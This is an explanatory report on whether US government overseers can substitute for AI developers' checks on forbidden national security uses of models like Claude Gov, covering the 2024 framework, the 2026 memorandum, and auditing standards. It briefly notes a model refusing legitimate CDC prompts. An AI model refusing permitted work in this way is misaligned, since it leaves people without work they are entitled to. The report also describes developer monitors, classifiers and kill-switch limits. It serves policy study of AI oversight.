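# Government oversight of national security AI as a substitute for developers' own checks

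## How usage limits and government oversight work on classified networks

US military and intelligence agencies buy some of their most capable artificial intelligence from commercial developers. These companies train large language models, which are programs that write text, analyze documents and carry out tasks on written instruction, and supply them under terms that forbid certain uses. A developer can watch for breaches by ordinary customers because their requests pass through computers it can monitor. But when an agency uses a model on a classified network, the developer may hand it over and see nothing afterwards. Detecting a forbidden use then depends on the government's own lawyers, inspectors general, auditors, congressional committees and judges.

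Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). (Since September 2025 the government has also called the department the Department of War.) Much of the technical detail became public only because Anthropic and the department disputed contract terms in early 2026, and Anthropic had to describe in court what it can and cannot see.

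### What a usage limit is

A usage limit is a rule in the developer's contract or policy that forbids a particular use, whether or not the law also forbids it. Some limits repeat the law, such as the ban on selling illegal drugs in Anthropic's general policy. Others forbid things that a government may lawfully do, such as designing weapons or watching people without their consent. Applying all of these limits to an army or a spy agency would rule out much of its work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* therefore lets the company write looser terms for certain government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

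The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, Anthropic's looser terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Two prohibitions stayed in place throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic describes as warfare without human oversight.

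Anthropic defends its limits on weapons and surveillance on different grounds. Its case on weapons is mainly about reliability, since it has neither trained nor tested Claude for that use. On surveillance, it also argues that AI can analyze data about Americans at a speed and scale Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the existing statutes. If others checked these limits on the developer's behalf, a government laboratory could in principle show that a model is reliable enough for a weapon, but a lawyer applying the existing surveillance statutes could not answer the objection that they are out of date.

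### How a developer checks its limits, and what it loses on a classified network

Developer verification, in which a developer checks that customers keep to its limits, usually starts with automated detection. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort content by whether it seems to break a rule), reasoning models, blocklists and user reports. Staff may then review what the software flags. Google logs data for abuse monitoring and lets authorized employees examine it. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may then email the customer, limit or suspend access, or close the account as a last resort.

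Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans. The ban total includes breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules, so it is not a count of forbidden uses, and it does not measure how many breaches went unnoticed. The figures do show that a developer with access to its own service routinely enforces its rules and makes mistakes that only a second review will catch.

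All of this depends on data reaching the developer. Government information systems used for intelligence, military command or other classified work, legally termed "national security systems", often prevent that data from leaving. The extreme case is an air-gapped network, which has no physical connection to the internet and therefore can't send data to the developer over it.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, instead has a reduced monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change what the model does. Anthropic also cannot view the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported on an April court filing in which the company denied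 having any "kill switch". The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the usage policy for defense work is "a purely contractual limit". The wider litigation continues. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in September 2026 and that the company asked for a rehearing. In the California case, though, Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to deployed models went unrebutted.

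Developers train models to refuse some requests, and that training remains in place on a classified network. But refusals are a weak substitute for checking how a model is used. Claude Gov is designed to refuse less than the commercial version. Refusals also depend on what the prompt reveals, so a request to sort a list of names may look the same whatever the list is for. When a model on a closed network does refuse, the developer receives no report.

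Anthropic hears about some problems from its customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this once it knew. But an agency has much more reason to report a model that refuses legitimate work than to report a forbidden use that went smoothly.

Classification alone does not remove every check. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI expects this to let it verify independently that the department respects its limits. This is the company's own account, and Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute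 reflects governance failures* that the full scope of the safeguards remains uncertain because the contract is not public. Still, the contrast with Claude Gov suggests that what a developer loses depends on who runs the software and who holds a clearance, as well as on the secrecy of the work. A classifier could still run on an air-gapped network, but its results would stay there unless the agency let someone carry them out.

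### The government's overseers

Agency lawyers and privacy officers are the overseers closest to the work. A general counsel's office advises on whether a proposed program is legal, and military lawyers advise commanders on operations. A 2007 statute requires the main security agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers, who send periodic reports to Congress but, like the general counsel, answer to the head of the agency. These lawyers and officers can object before a use begins, but they work for the official whose program they are reviewing.

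An inspector general also works inside an agency, but audits and investigates it. Inspectors general report both to the agency's head and to Congress, which the head does not control.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a congressional agency that audits the executive branch. Its director, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term, which shields the office from changes of administration. GAO mostly takes up subjects that a committee requests or a statute requires, and it cannot force agencies to adopt its recommendations.

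Four congressional committees matter most for overseeing national security AI. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies and receive classified information. The House and Senate armed services committees oversee the Defense Department and draft the annual bill that sets its policy. Members answer to their own chamber and to voters, but secrecy rules restrict what they can tell either.

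The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, whom the Chief Justice selects. It rules on government requests to conduct certain kinds of surveillance for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only the government's side. It doesn't report to any agency or committee, but a special court of review, and above that the Supreme Court, can overturn its decisions. Its authority covers surveillance under particular statutes, so it would never hear a question about an AI model in a weapon.

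None of these bodies reports to a developer.

### Lawful use and permitted use

Government overseers mainly check whether an agency obeyed the law and its own policies, while a developer with a usage limit wants to know whether the agency kept its contract. The answers are often the same, so people can easily mistake a clean legal review for proof that the agency followed the limit.

An autonomous weapons program could pass government review and still violate a developer's usage limits. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. As Rosen notes, it requires rigorous testing before they are deployed, and it is internal policy, not statute. Suppose the department built Claude into a drone that selects and strikes targets without human oversight, tested the drone thoroughly, obtained every internal approval and used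 it only against lawful military targets. A department lawyer could review the whole program and correctly find that it complied with the law and department policy, even though it breached Anthropic's contract.

The government does not dispute that the two standards differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case against Anthropic in March 2026, objected that its terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

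How far a developer's usage limits differ from the government's own rules depends on the wording of the contract. OpenAI's published clause on weapons bars its system from directing them independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a government lawyer who applies the department's rules correctly will also have answered most of the contractual question. Anthropic's prohibition is unconditional, so the same lawyer would have to check the contract separately, and would need a reason to do so. An agency could also break a record-keeping law while staying within every usage limit.

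### Five links between a forbidden use and the developer

For government oversight to do the work of developer verification, a forbidden use has to pass through five links:

1. Someone or something records the use, in enough detail to show what the model did.
2. A person independent of those who ordered the use reviews the record.
3. The reviewer judges the use against the developer's limit, and not only against the law.
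4. An official with the authority to do so corrects the breach, by stopping the use or changing it.
5. The government discloses the breach to the developer.

A chain like this is less reliable than any one of its links. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds for 80% of forbidden uses, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other two-thirds or so of forbidden uses would escape correction or never come to the developer's notice.

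If the chance of disclosure falls to 0.1, which may be more realistic where the facts are secret, the chance of the full sequence drops to about 4%. Improving the other steps would then help little, because even with perfect recording, review, judgment and correction, the developer would learn of only one breach in ten.

Correcting a violation without disclosing it requires only the first four links. If each has a 0.8 probability, the chance of correction is about 41%. That might be enough for a developer that only wants the use to stop. But a developer must know about a violation before it can retrain the model, renegotiate the clause, correct what it has told the public or terminate the contract, as OpenAI says it could if the government violated the terms.

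Links other than disclosure could also be far below 0.8. If reviewers consult the developer's limit in only one case in ten, because their job is to apply the law, the chance of correction falls from 41% to about 5%, even if everyone is diligent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the links are independent. Without it, five links at 0.8 could give any result from 0 to 80%. The result is 80% when the links all fail on the same fifth of uses. Those failures could fall on the programs a developer might worry about most, because a program that very few people know about is likely to have thin records, few reviewers and no disclosure, all at once.

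### What auditors require before they rely on someone else's checks

Accountants have faced a version of this problem for decades. A company's outside auditor gives an opinion on its accounts, but many companies also have internal auditors who have already examined much of the same material. The outside auditor would save time by using the internal auditors' work, but the internal auditors are on the company's payroll.

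Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), an outside auditor may use the work of a company's internal auditors only if they meet three conditions. Their position in the organization and the policies that govern them must support their objectivity, they must be competent, and they must work by a systematic and disciplined method, with quality control. Similar checks by other employees count only as part of the company's internal controls, which the outside auditor has to test like any other control.

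The American rule is similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its standard AS 2605 tells the auditor to assess "the competence and objectivity of the internal audit function", as quoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The older text of the standard, *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, gives a sense of what this involves. To judge objectivity, the auditor considers how senior an officer the chief internal auditor reports to, whether the chief internal auditor has direct access to the board, and who oversees decisions about the chief internal auditor's employment. To judge competence, the auditor looks at training, certification and the quality of written reports.

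The first question in that text, before the other two, is whether the internal work is relevant. Internal auditors may have done a very good study of how efficiently managers make decisions, but an outside auditor ordinarily learns nothing about the accounts from it. Similarly, a legal review of a classified AI program ordinarily doesn't show whether anyone complied with a usage limit that goes beyond the law. An inspector general could be objective, competent and systematic and still not have examined what the developer needs to know.

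Even when the internal auditors pass the tests, ISA 610 holds the outside auditor solely responsible for the opinion and requires the outside auditor to make all the significant judgments. The outside auditor must also read the internal auditors' reports, test whether their evidence supports their conclusions, and repeat some of their work. The more judgment a question takes, and the higher the risk of serious error, the more work the outside auditor must do directly. For high-risk items, the older PCAOB text explicitly rules out relying on internal work alone.

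The comparison with auditors shows how much a party normally has to do to rely on someone else's review, although a developer, unlike an auditor, has no statutory right to see its customer's records and signs no opinion on the customer's conduct. With Claude Gov, Anthropic has no access to the prompts or risk scores it would need to repeat anyone's review. Mass surveillance and autonomous killing are high-risk questions that take a good deal of judgment, so by the auditors' reasoning they call for the most direct checking.

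ISA 610 offers a middle course called direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out procedures under the outside auditor's direction and review. The company must first agree in writing that they may follow the outside auditor's instructions and that it will not interfere. An equivalent on a classified network could have a cleared inspector run the developer's own test on the logs and report back only whether the limit held. However, the IAASB does not let internal auditors make significant judgments for the outside auditor this way, and the outside auditor's review must include going back to the underlying evidence.

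## The 2024 framework and its list of prohibited uses

On October 24, 2024, the Biden administration gave US national security agencies a list of forbidden uses of AI. The list is in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a presidential order known as NSM-25. Where such a rule matches a developer's usage limit, officials who enforce the rule also enforce the limit.

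The framework covered AI that formed part of a national security system, whether built or bought, new or already in use. Other federal uses of AI came under M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). All the intelligence agencies had to follow the framework, as did any other agency that used AI on a national security system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the president's national security staff, was exempt. The framework created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and a committee of the National Security Council could revise it.

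### The nine prohibited uses

A general rule came first: agencies must not use AI in ways that break domestic or international law, or that pose "unacceptable levels of risk". The framework then barred them from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things:

1. Profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights, such as free speech and assembly.
2. Unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer.
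3. Unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion.
4. Detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who consent.
5. Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone, such as an image of their face.
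6. Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the agency has rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversee the estimates.
7. Make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum and entry to the country.
8. Circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader.
9. Remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

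### How the qualifiers narrow the list

Because the list's opening words make the prohibitions depend on intent, an agency could produce a forbidden result without breaking a rule. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank 10,000 travelers by security risk, and the model gives weight to attendance at political rallies. The ranking would single people out for protected activity, even though the analyst only meant to find dangerous travelers. A reviewer might find the pattern in a full log of prompts and answers, but would also need to know what the analyst was trying to do to prove a breach. If officials noticed the pattern and kept using the ranking, intent would be much easier to show.

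The word "solely" narrows the rules on tracking people for exercising their rights, on biometric inference and on AI-written intelligence. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Just Security in October 2024 that agencies can typically point to some factor besides a person's speech. In the travelers example, a rally plus a trip abroad might be enough. Without the word, the tracking rule could stop an agency from following someone who openly recruits for a terrorist group. But the word also makes the rules easy to get around. An analyst who adds a paragraph to a machine-written report could argue that the report no longer rests solely on AI output and needs no warning.

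The framework's rules on free speech, access to a lawyer and discrimination include the word "unlawfully", so they prohibit only conduct that was already illegal. Under the framework, a breach would also count as misuse of AI, which agencies needed a process for reporting.

The remaining rules do not depend on a finding that the conduct is illegal. The casualty rule is a conditional permission, since an agency may go ahead if it tests its system and supervises the estimates. The immigration rule has no exception, but it covers only the final decision, so a model could still recommend an outcome for an official to sign. The nuclear rule also has no exception. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to the same principle three weeks after the framework came out.

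These rules are the most interesting on the list for a developer, because they gave government reviewers a reason to object to a lawful use.

### High-impact uses and their safeguards

Some uses were risky but permitted, and the framework called these "high-impact". A use fell into this category if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against that definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

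- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job or immigration status
- determining someone's immigration status
- designing or handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons
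- deploying malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, where it might spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI as the only means
- activities that OMB had already listed as risky for civilian agencies, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration

Patel gave facial recognition and social media monitoring as examples from OMB's list.

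Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to apply safeguards to high-impact AI, including systems already in use. They first had to write a risk and impact assessment that showed AI suited the task better than the alternatives, described how the system might fail and assessed the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

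The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting, look for unlawful bias, and train operators to understand its failures and not defer to it too readily. Someone had to be clearly accountable for decisions that relied on AI. Operators needed a protected way to report unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses. Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it and periodically have people review whether the risks had changed.

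The framework also called for an independent evaluation, but only "to the extent practicable". A reviewer counted as independent if they were not directly involved in developing the system, so an agency's own chief AI officer could qualify. That officer also had to remove barriers to the agency's responsible use of AI. In addition, the officer either chaired the governance board that received the evaluation or chose its chair. An outside auditor deciding whether to rely on such a review would question its objectivity.

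These evaluations examined a system and its planned use, which works well for software that does one job. But a general-purpose language model might be used to summarize shipping records and then to sort a list of names. The framework did not require agencies to keep the prompts and outputs that would show a reviewer which tasks the model had been used for.

Some public evidence of how such safeguards work comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which applied OMB's similar civilian rules in 2024. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), written by the department's chief AI officer at the time, describes a review of Hurricane Score, a program that estimates whether someone released from immigration detention will fail to comply with electronic monitoring. Reviewers found that the immigration agency had not tested the program enough for bias. Hysen's team then helped compare the scores with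 who had absconded, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. OMB's rules required DHS to shut the program down if it did not comply by December 1, 2024. So an internal review can find a gap and get it filled, at least when the review has a deadline and a senior official behind it.

Hysen's account also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who applies the definition. DHS classed 39 uses as affecting safety or rights. Hysen decided that another 27 did not, although they fell into categories that OMB presumed to be risky. One of the 27 was a network of border surveillance towers whose AI only distinguishes people from similar shapes, with an agent reviewing every alert. The reasoning seems sound, and DHS published it. DHS also told the border agency to apply the safeguards anyway. An agency that made the same decision about a classified system would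 not have had to report it to anyone outside the agency.

### Waivers

A chief AI officer could waive one or more safeguards for a particular system, but could not delegate that power. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, then explain in writing how the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last reason gave the officer wide discretion. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times.

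The officer had to report each waiver granted or revoked to agency leadership immediately, and send the justification and evidence to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads also had to publish a yearly count of all waivers and of those still active. The count would have shown how common waivers were, but not which systems they covered, which safeguards were missing or who the suppliers were.

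Agencies could not get a waiver for a prohibited use, as Liang noted. They did not need a waiver for a use they had judged not to be high-impact, and that use would not appear in the count or the inventory.

### Where the information went

The table lists what agencies had to report under the framework and NSM-25, and who received it.

| Information | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of a high-impact system | The agency's AI governance board |
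| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, with their purposes, benefits and risks | The agency head and the national security adviser |
| Each waiver granted or revoked | Agency leadership, the department head and the national security adviser |
| Yearly number of waivers | The public |
| Misuse found through monitoring | Agency leadership, the chief AI officer, and the Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence where applicable; the national security adviser "as appropriate" |
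| Yearly report by the agency's AI oversight official | The agency head, and the public as far as secrecy allowed |
| Prohibited or high-impact categories that a department added | The national security adviser and the public, apart from classified annexes |

The rule on misuse was weaker than the table suggests. Agencies had to have processes for reporting, investigating and correcting misuse. But the framework named the recipients of those reports only under tasks that "should be considered" for oversight officials, so an agency could handle the reporting differently.

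The framework did not mention inspectors general. A general clause left existing overseers to work under their own statutes, so an inspector general could still have audited an AI program. But the framework did not require agencies to send inspectors general the inventory, the waivers or the misuse reports.

Congress was not on the distribution list either, and NSM-25 required yearly progress reports only to the president. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had been a legal adviser to the National Security Council, criticized this in Just Security, arguing that when agencies work in secret, it is especially important that they justify their decisions to people at some distance from them. Congress did have one indirect route to the information, because privacy and civil liberties officers had to include every waiver in their existing reports under the 2007 statute. Patel doubted that these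 reports would contain much, since such reports had often been sanitized.

Developers mostly supplied information. If an agency could not see the data used to train or test a commercial model, it had to get a description from the provider. Oversight officials were also supposed to consider feedback from the private sector, among other groups. But agencies had no obligation to tell a developer how they used its model, or that someone had misused it. NSM-25 called for procedures to share information when a contractor's AI system showed risks to safety or rights, but under them the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would inform each other, not the contractor.

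### Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, had no equivalent in the framework.

The 2024 framework barred agencies from singling people out for tracking because they had exercised their rights, which a program that tracks everyone does not do. Suppose an agency bought the location records of every phone in an American city and had a model build a profile of each owner. If the purchase was lawful and the agency was not pursuing anyone for their speech, none of the framework's nine rules would clearly forbid the program. It might well count as high-impact, but the agency could still go ahead after assessing the risks, testing the model and training its operators.

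Departments could add their own prohibitions, and DHS came close to filling this gap. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* describes a January 2025 directive that bars staff from using AI for "unlawful or improper" surveillance that is systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale. According to CDO Magazine, the directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. "Improper" could include legal surveillance, which would bring the rule closer to Anthropic's. But DHS would decide what was improper, and the directive did not bind the military or the rest of the intelligence community.

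The framework's only sentence on weapons left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which does not ban them. A drone that chose and struck its own targets could therefore have complied with the framework, as long as it did not rely on AI casualty estimates that nobody had tested or supervised. It is unclear whether the department had to list such a weapon in its inventory of high-impact uses, or whether the reference to the directive replaced that duty. In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

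### The argument over the framework in 2024

The administration argued mainly that clear rules would help agencies adopt AI faster. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech introducing the policy that "uncertainty breeds caution" (Liang). On this view, an official who does not know whether a use is allowed will often do nothing, and a short list of prohibitions makes it easier to approve everything else. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) quotes a senior official who also warned that the country risked "a strategic surprise by our rivals" if it failed to adopt the technology. *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* (Klepper, 2024) reports that several industry figures praised the policy to the Associated Press.

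Even some skeptics thought the framework was an improvement. In a July 2024 letter to the White House, published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil society groups had complained that little was known about the AI that national security agencies were using. OMB's civilian rules did not cover those systems, and Patel noted that the European Union's AI Act did not either. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, described the earlier arrangements in Just Security as a "fragmented patchwork". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, was encouraged that the list of prohibited uses existed at all and that it included emotion detection, despite the exception for lawful and justified reasons.

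Most of the criticism concerned who would do the checking. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that agencies would be allowed to "police themselves". *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar complaint from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) found in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) that oversight would happen mostly within each agency, with no clear requirement for independent oversight. Rosen objected in particular to intelligence agencies overseeing their own waivers, and compared this to "grading its own homework".

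Patel cited DHS as evidence for this worry. The department already had a privacy office and a civil rights office, the kind of internal overseers the framework relied on. By Patel's account, these offices had weak powers and lacked support from leadership, so they had consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. This record is consistent with the Hurricane Score review, because internal overseers seem able to correct a technical fault when the leadership wants it corrected, but much less able to stop a program that the leadership wants. A developer worried about a deliberate breach of its usage limits would be relying on them to stop a breach that the leadership wanted.

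The critics usually called for a reviewer outside the agency. Patel suggested that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, could do the work or serve as a model for it. Deeks proposed that the National Security Council lead a joint review of high-impact operations by several agencies. A joint review would have stayed within the executive branch, but the agency that wanted to use the AI would not have been the only one judging it.

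### What agencies did before the repeal

By the end of 2024, the Defense Department's AI office was writing department-wide guidance on the new safeguards, according to the department's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). The statement also reports that the department had no waivers, but this refers to waivers from OMB's civilian rules, not from the framework.

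The intelligence agencies got further, at least on paper. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed a directive on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required the intelligence community to adopt the framework's use restrictions and safeguards as the minimum for its own risk rules. Each agency had to set up procedures for reporting misuse, keep an inventory of restricted uses, and report waivers within three days to a chief AI officer for the whole community. Agencies also had to audit their AI periodically for compliance, which the framework had not clearly required, but they would do this themselves. ODNI made technical amendments to the directive in response to the Trump administration's first orders, and the amended version still relied on the framework.

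DHS issued its directive with the added prohibitions in the same month. It had left its intelligence and national security systems out of its public inventory of 158 AI uses. Hysen had promised that the department would explain in April 2025 how it would meet the framework's requirements for those systems.

No agency appears to have published the yearly waiver count, although the framework was in force for more than nineteen months. DHS's list is also the closest thing to a published set of added prohibitions. ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025), which covers 2024, records that the office used ethics documents from 2020 and 2022 to advise the intelligence community's new council of chief AI officers. The safeguards were not yet due in 2024, so the report could not have shown how agencies applied them. Some agencies may have followed the framework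 closely in classified work, but a developer had no public record to check.

Patel warned in 2024 that the Biden rules might not survive a new administration. By March 2026 the intelligence director's office was drafting a different framework to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). President Trump left the Biden rules in place for more than sixteen months, then rescinded them by memorandum on June 5, 2026. The memorandum contains no comparable framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

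## The 2026 memorandum that replaced the framework

The Defense Department turned against usage limits five months before the White House did. In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for models free of usage constraints on lawful military applications. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, vendors would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

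A developer that signs a contract on those terms gives up its own limits on use. Every lawful use is then permitted, so a government reviewer can check only whether the use is legal.

Anthropic refused to sign such terms, and its dispute with the department influenced NSPM-11, the memorandum President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as seeing "no other interpretation".

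### What the memorandum repealed

One sentence in the 2026 memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which covers the 2024 framework. The framework's safeguards, reporting duties and bans on certain uses ended that day. A replacement governance policy was not due until September 3, so unless the government issued it early, agencies spent about three months without common rules for high-impact uses.

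It is less clear what happened to the agency rules based on the framework, such as the intelligence community's directive and DHS's. NSPM-11 directs agencies to align their policies with the new guidance after it comes out, which suggests that some of these rules could remain in effect for a while. But an official who cited the repealed framework to object to a program would have a weak case.

### The accountability paragraph

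The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out the new limits on use in one paragraph. It bars national security agencies from building or using AI to censor, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that it is.

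Three of the nine repealed prohibitions have a partial counterpart in the 2026 memorandum. The ban on censorship replaces the old rule on free speech and is broader in one respect, because it omits the word "unlawfully". The right to a lawyer and protection from discrimination now depend on the general duty to obey the Constitution and the law. The ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance replaces the rule against tracking people solely for exercising their rights.

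The other six rules have no specific counterpart in the memorandum. They covered emotion detection, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, untested estimates of civilian casualties, final immigration decisions, unlabeled AI-written intelligence, and the human role in nuclear decisions. The memorandum's general testing requirement might catch an unreliable casualty estimator, and other laws or policies may forbid some of these uses. But all six rules also covered some lawful conduct, so their repeal removed most of the grounds on which a government reviewer could have objected to a lawful use.

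The surveillance ban offers little protection to a developer with a limit like Anthropic's. A program to profile a whole city from lawfully bought phone records would be authorized and lawful if the right official approved it, so the ban would not cover it.

EPIC also objected that the paragraph refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The wording can't take away anyone's statutory rights, because agencies must follow existing law when they carry out the memorandum. But it might affect how seriously a commander takes a noncitizen's complaint.

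Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) counts these among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy, but points out that the memorandum creates no oversight body or reporting requirement to enforce them. The 2024 framework's reviews were internal, but agencies at least had to write evaluations, keep an inventory and report waivers. Under NSPM-11, the commander who orders a use of AI may also be responsible for judging it. Inspectors general and congressional committees keep their existing statutory powers.

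Two of the memorandum's definitions affect whether anyone would notice a forbidden use. All AI must be "controllable", which means that someone can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it. An agency that took this requirement seriously would probably keep logs, but the memorandum does not require it to keep them or show them to anyone. "AI incident response" covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data, so it does not cover an authorized analyst who uses a working model for a forbidden purpose.

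### The provisions aimed at developers

The memorandum is much more specific about companies. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. This applies even to a company that has never done so and promises not to.

The memorandum leaves unclear which actions a company may take with government approval. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to modification. If so, a company could not hold a kill switch even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies the prior-approval exception to disabling and degrading as well, which would let an agency approve some developer control.

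Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement has no deadline and covers subcontractors, so a developer could lose business even if it sells through a larger contractor.

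An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. Breaking Defense cites the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of what this provision allows. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency must therefore tell the White House when it keeps a disfavored supplier, but NSPM-11 does not require it to report misuse of a model.

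The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may well apply it that way, but the text is narrower. The policies it refers to never mention usage limits or "any lawful use". A contract clause that forbids a use does not give the company the capability to prevent it, so Anthropic's purely contractual limits would arguably comply. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration still has to put the policy into effect contract by contract.

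### Which checks a developer can still make

NSPM-11 does not mention developers' logs, audits or on-site staff. The table applies its wording to the main methods of developer verification and enforcement.

| Method | Position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Remote shutdown or account suspension | Ruled out, at least without government approval |
| Classifier that lets the developer block requests | Ruled out, at least without government approval |
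| Classifier that only flags or scores requests | Open |
| New refusals added in an update | Need government approval if the change is material |
| Refusals trained into the model before delivery | Unclear, since they block some requests but the government accepts the model with them |
| Logs or summaries sent to the developer | Open, subject to secrecy rules and the contract |
| Cleared staff who observe but cannot intervene | Open |
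| Audit by a cleared third party | Open |
| Right to withdraw a cloud-hosted model after a breach | Probably ruled out while personnel depend on the model |

A developer may therefore watch for forbidden uses but generally may not stop them itself. This restriction changes little for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic says it cannot shut down or alter once deployed. It matters more for cloud deployments, where the company runs the software and could in principle turn it off.

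Calling the method "open" means only that the memorandum does not forbid it. An agency can still refuse to share its logs. A company that keeps asking for them may worry that officials will treat its requests as part of a "pattern of conduct".

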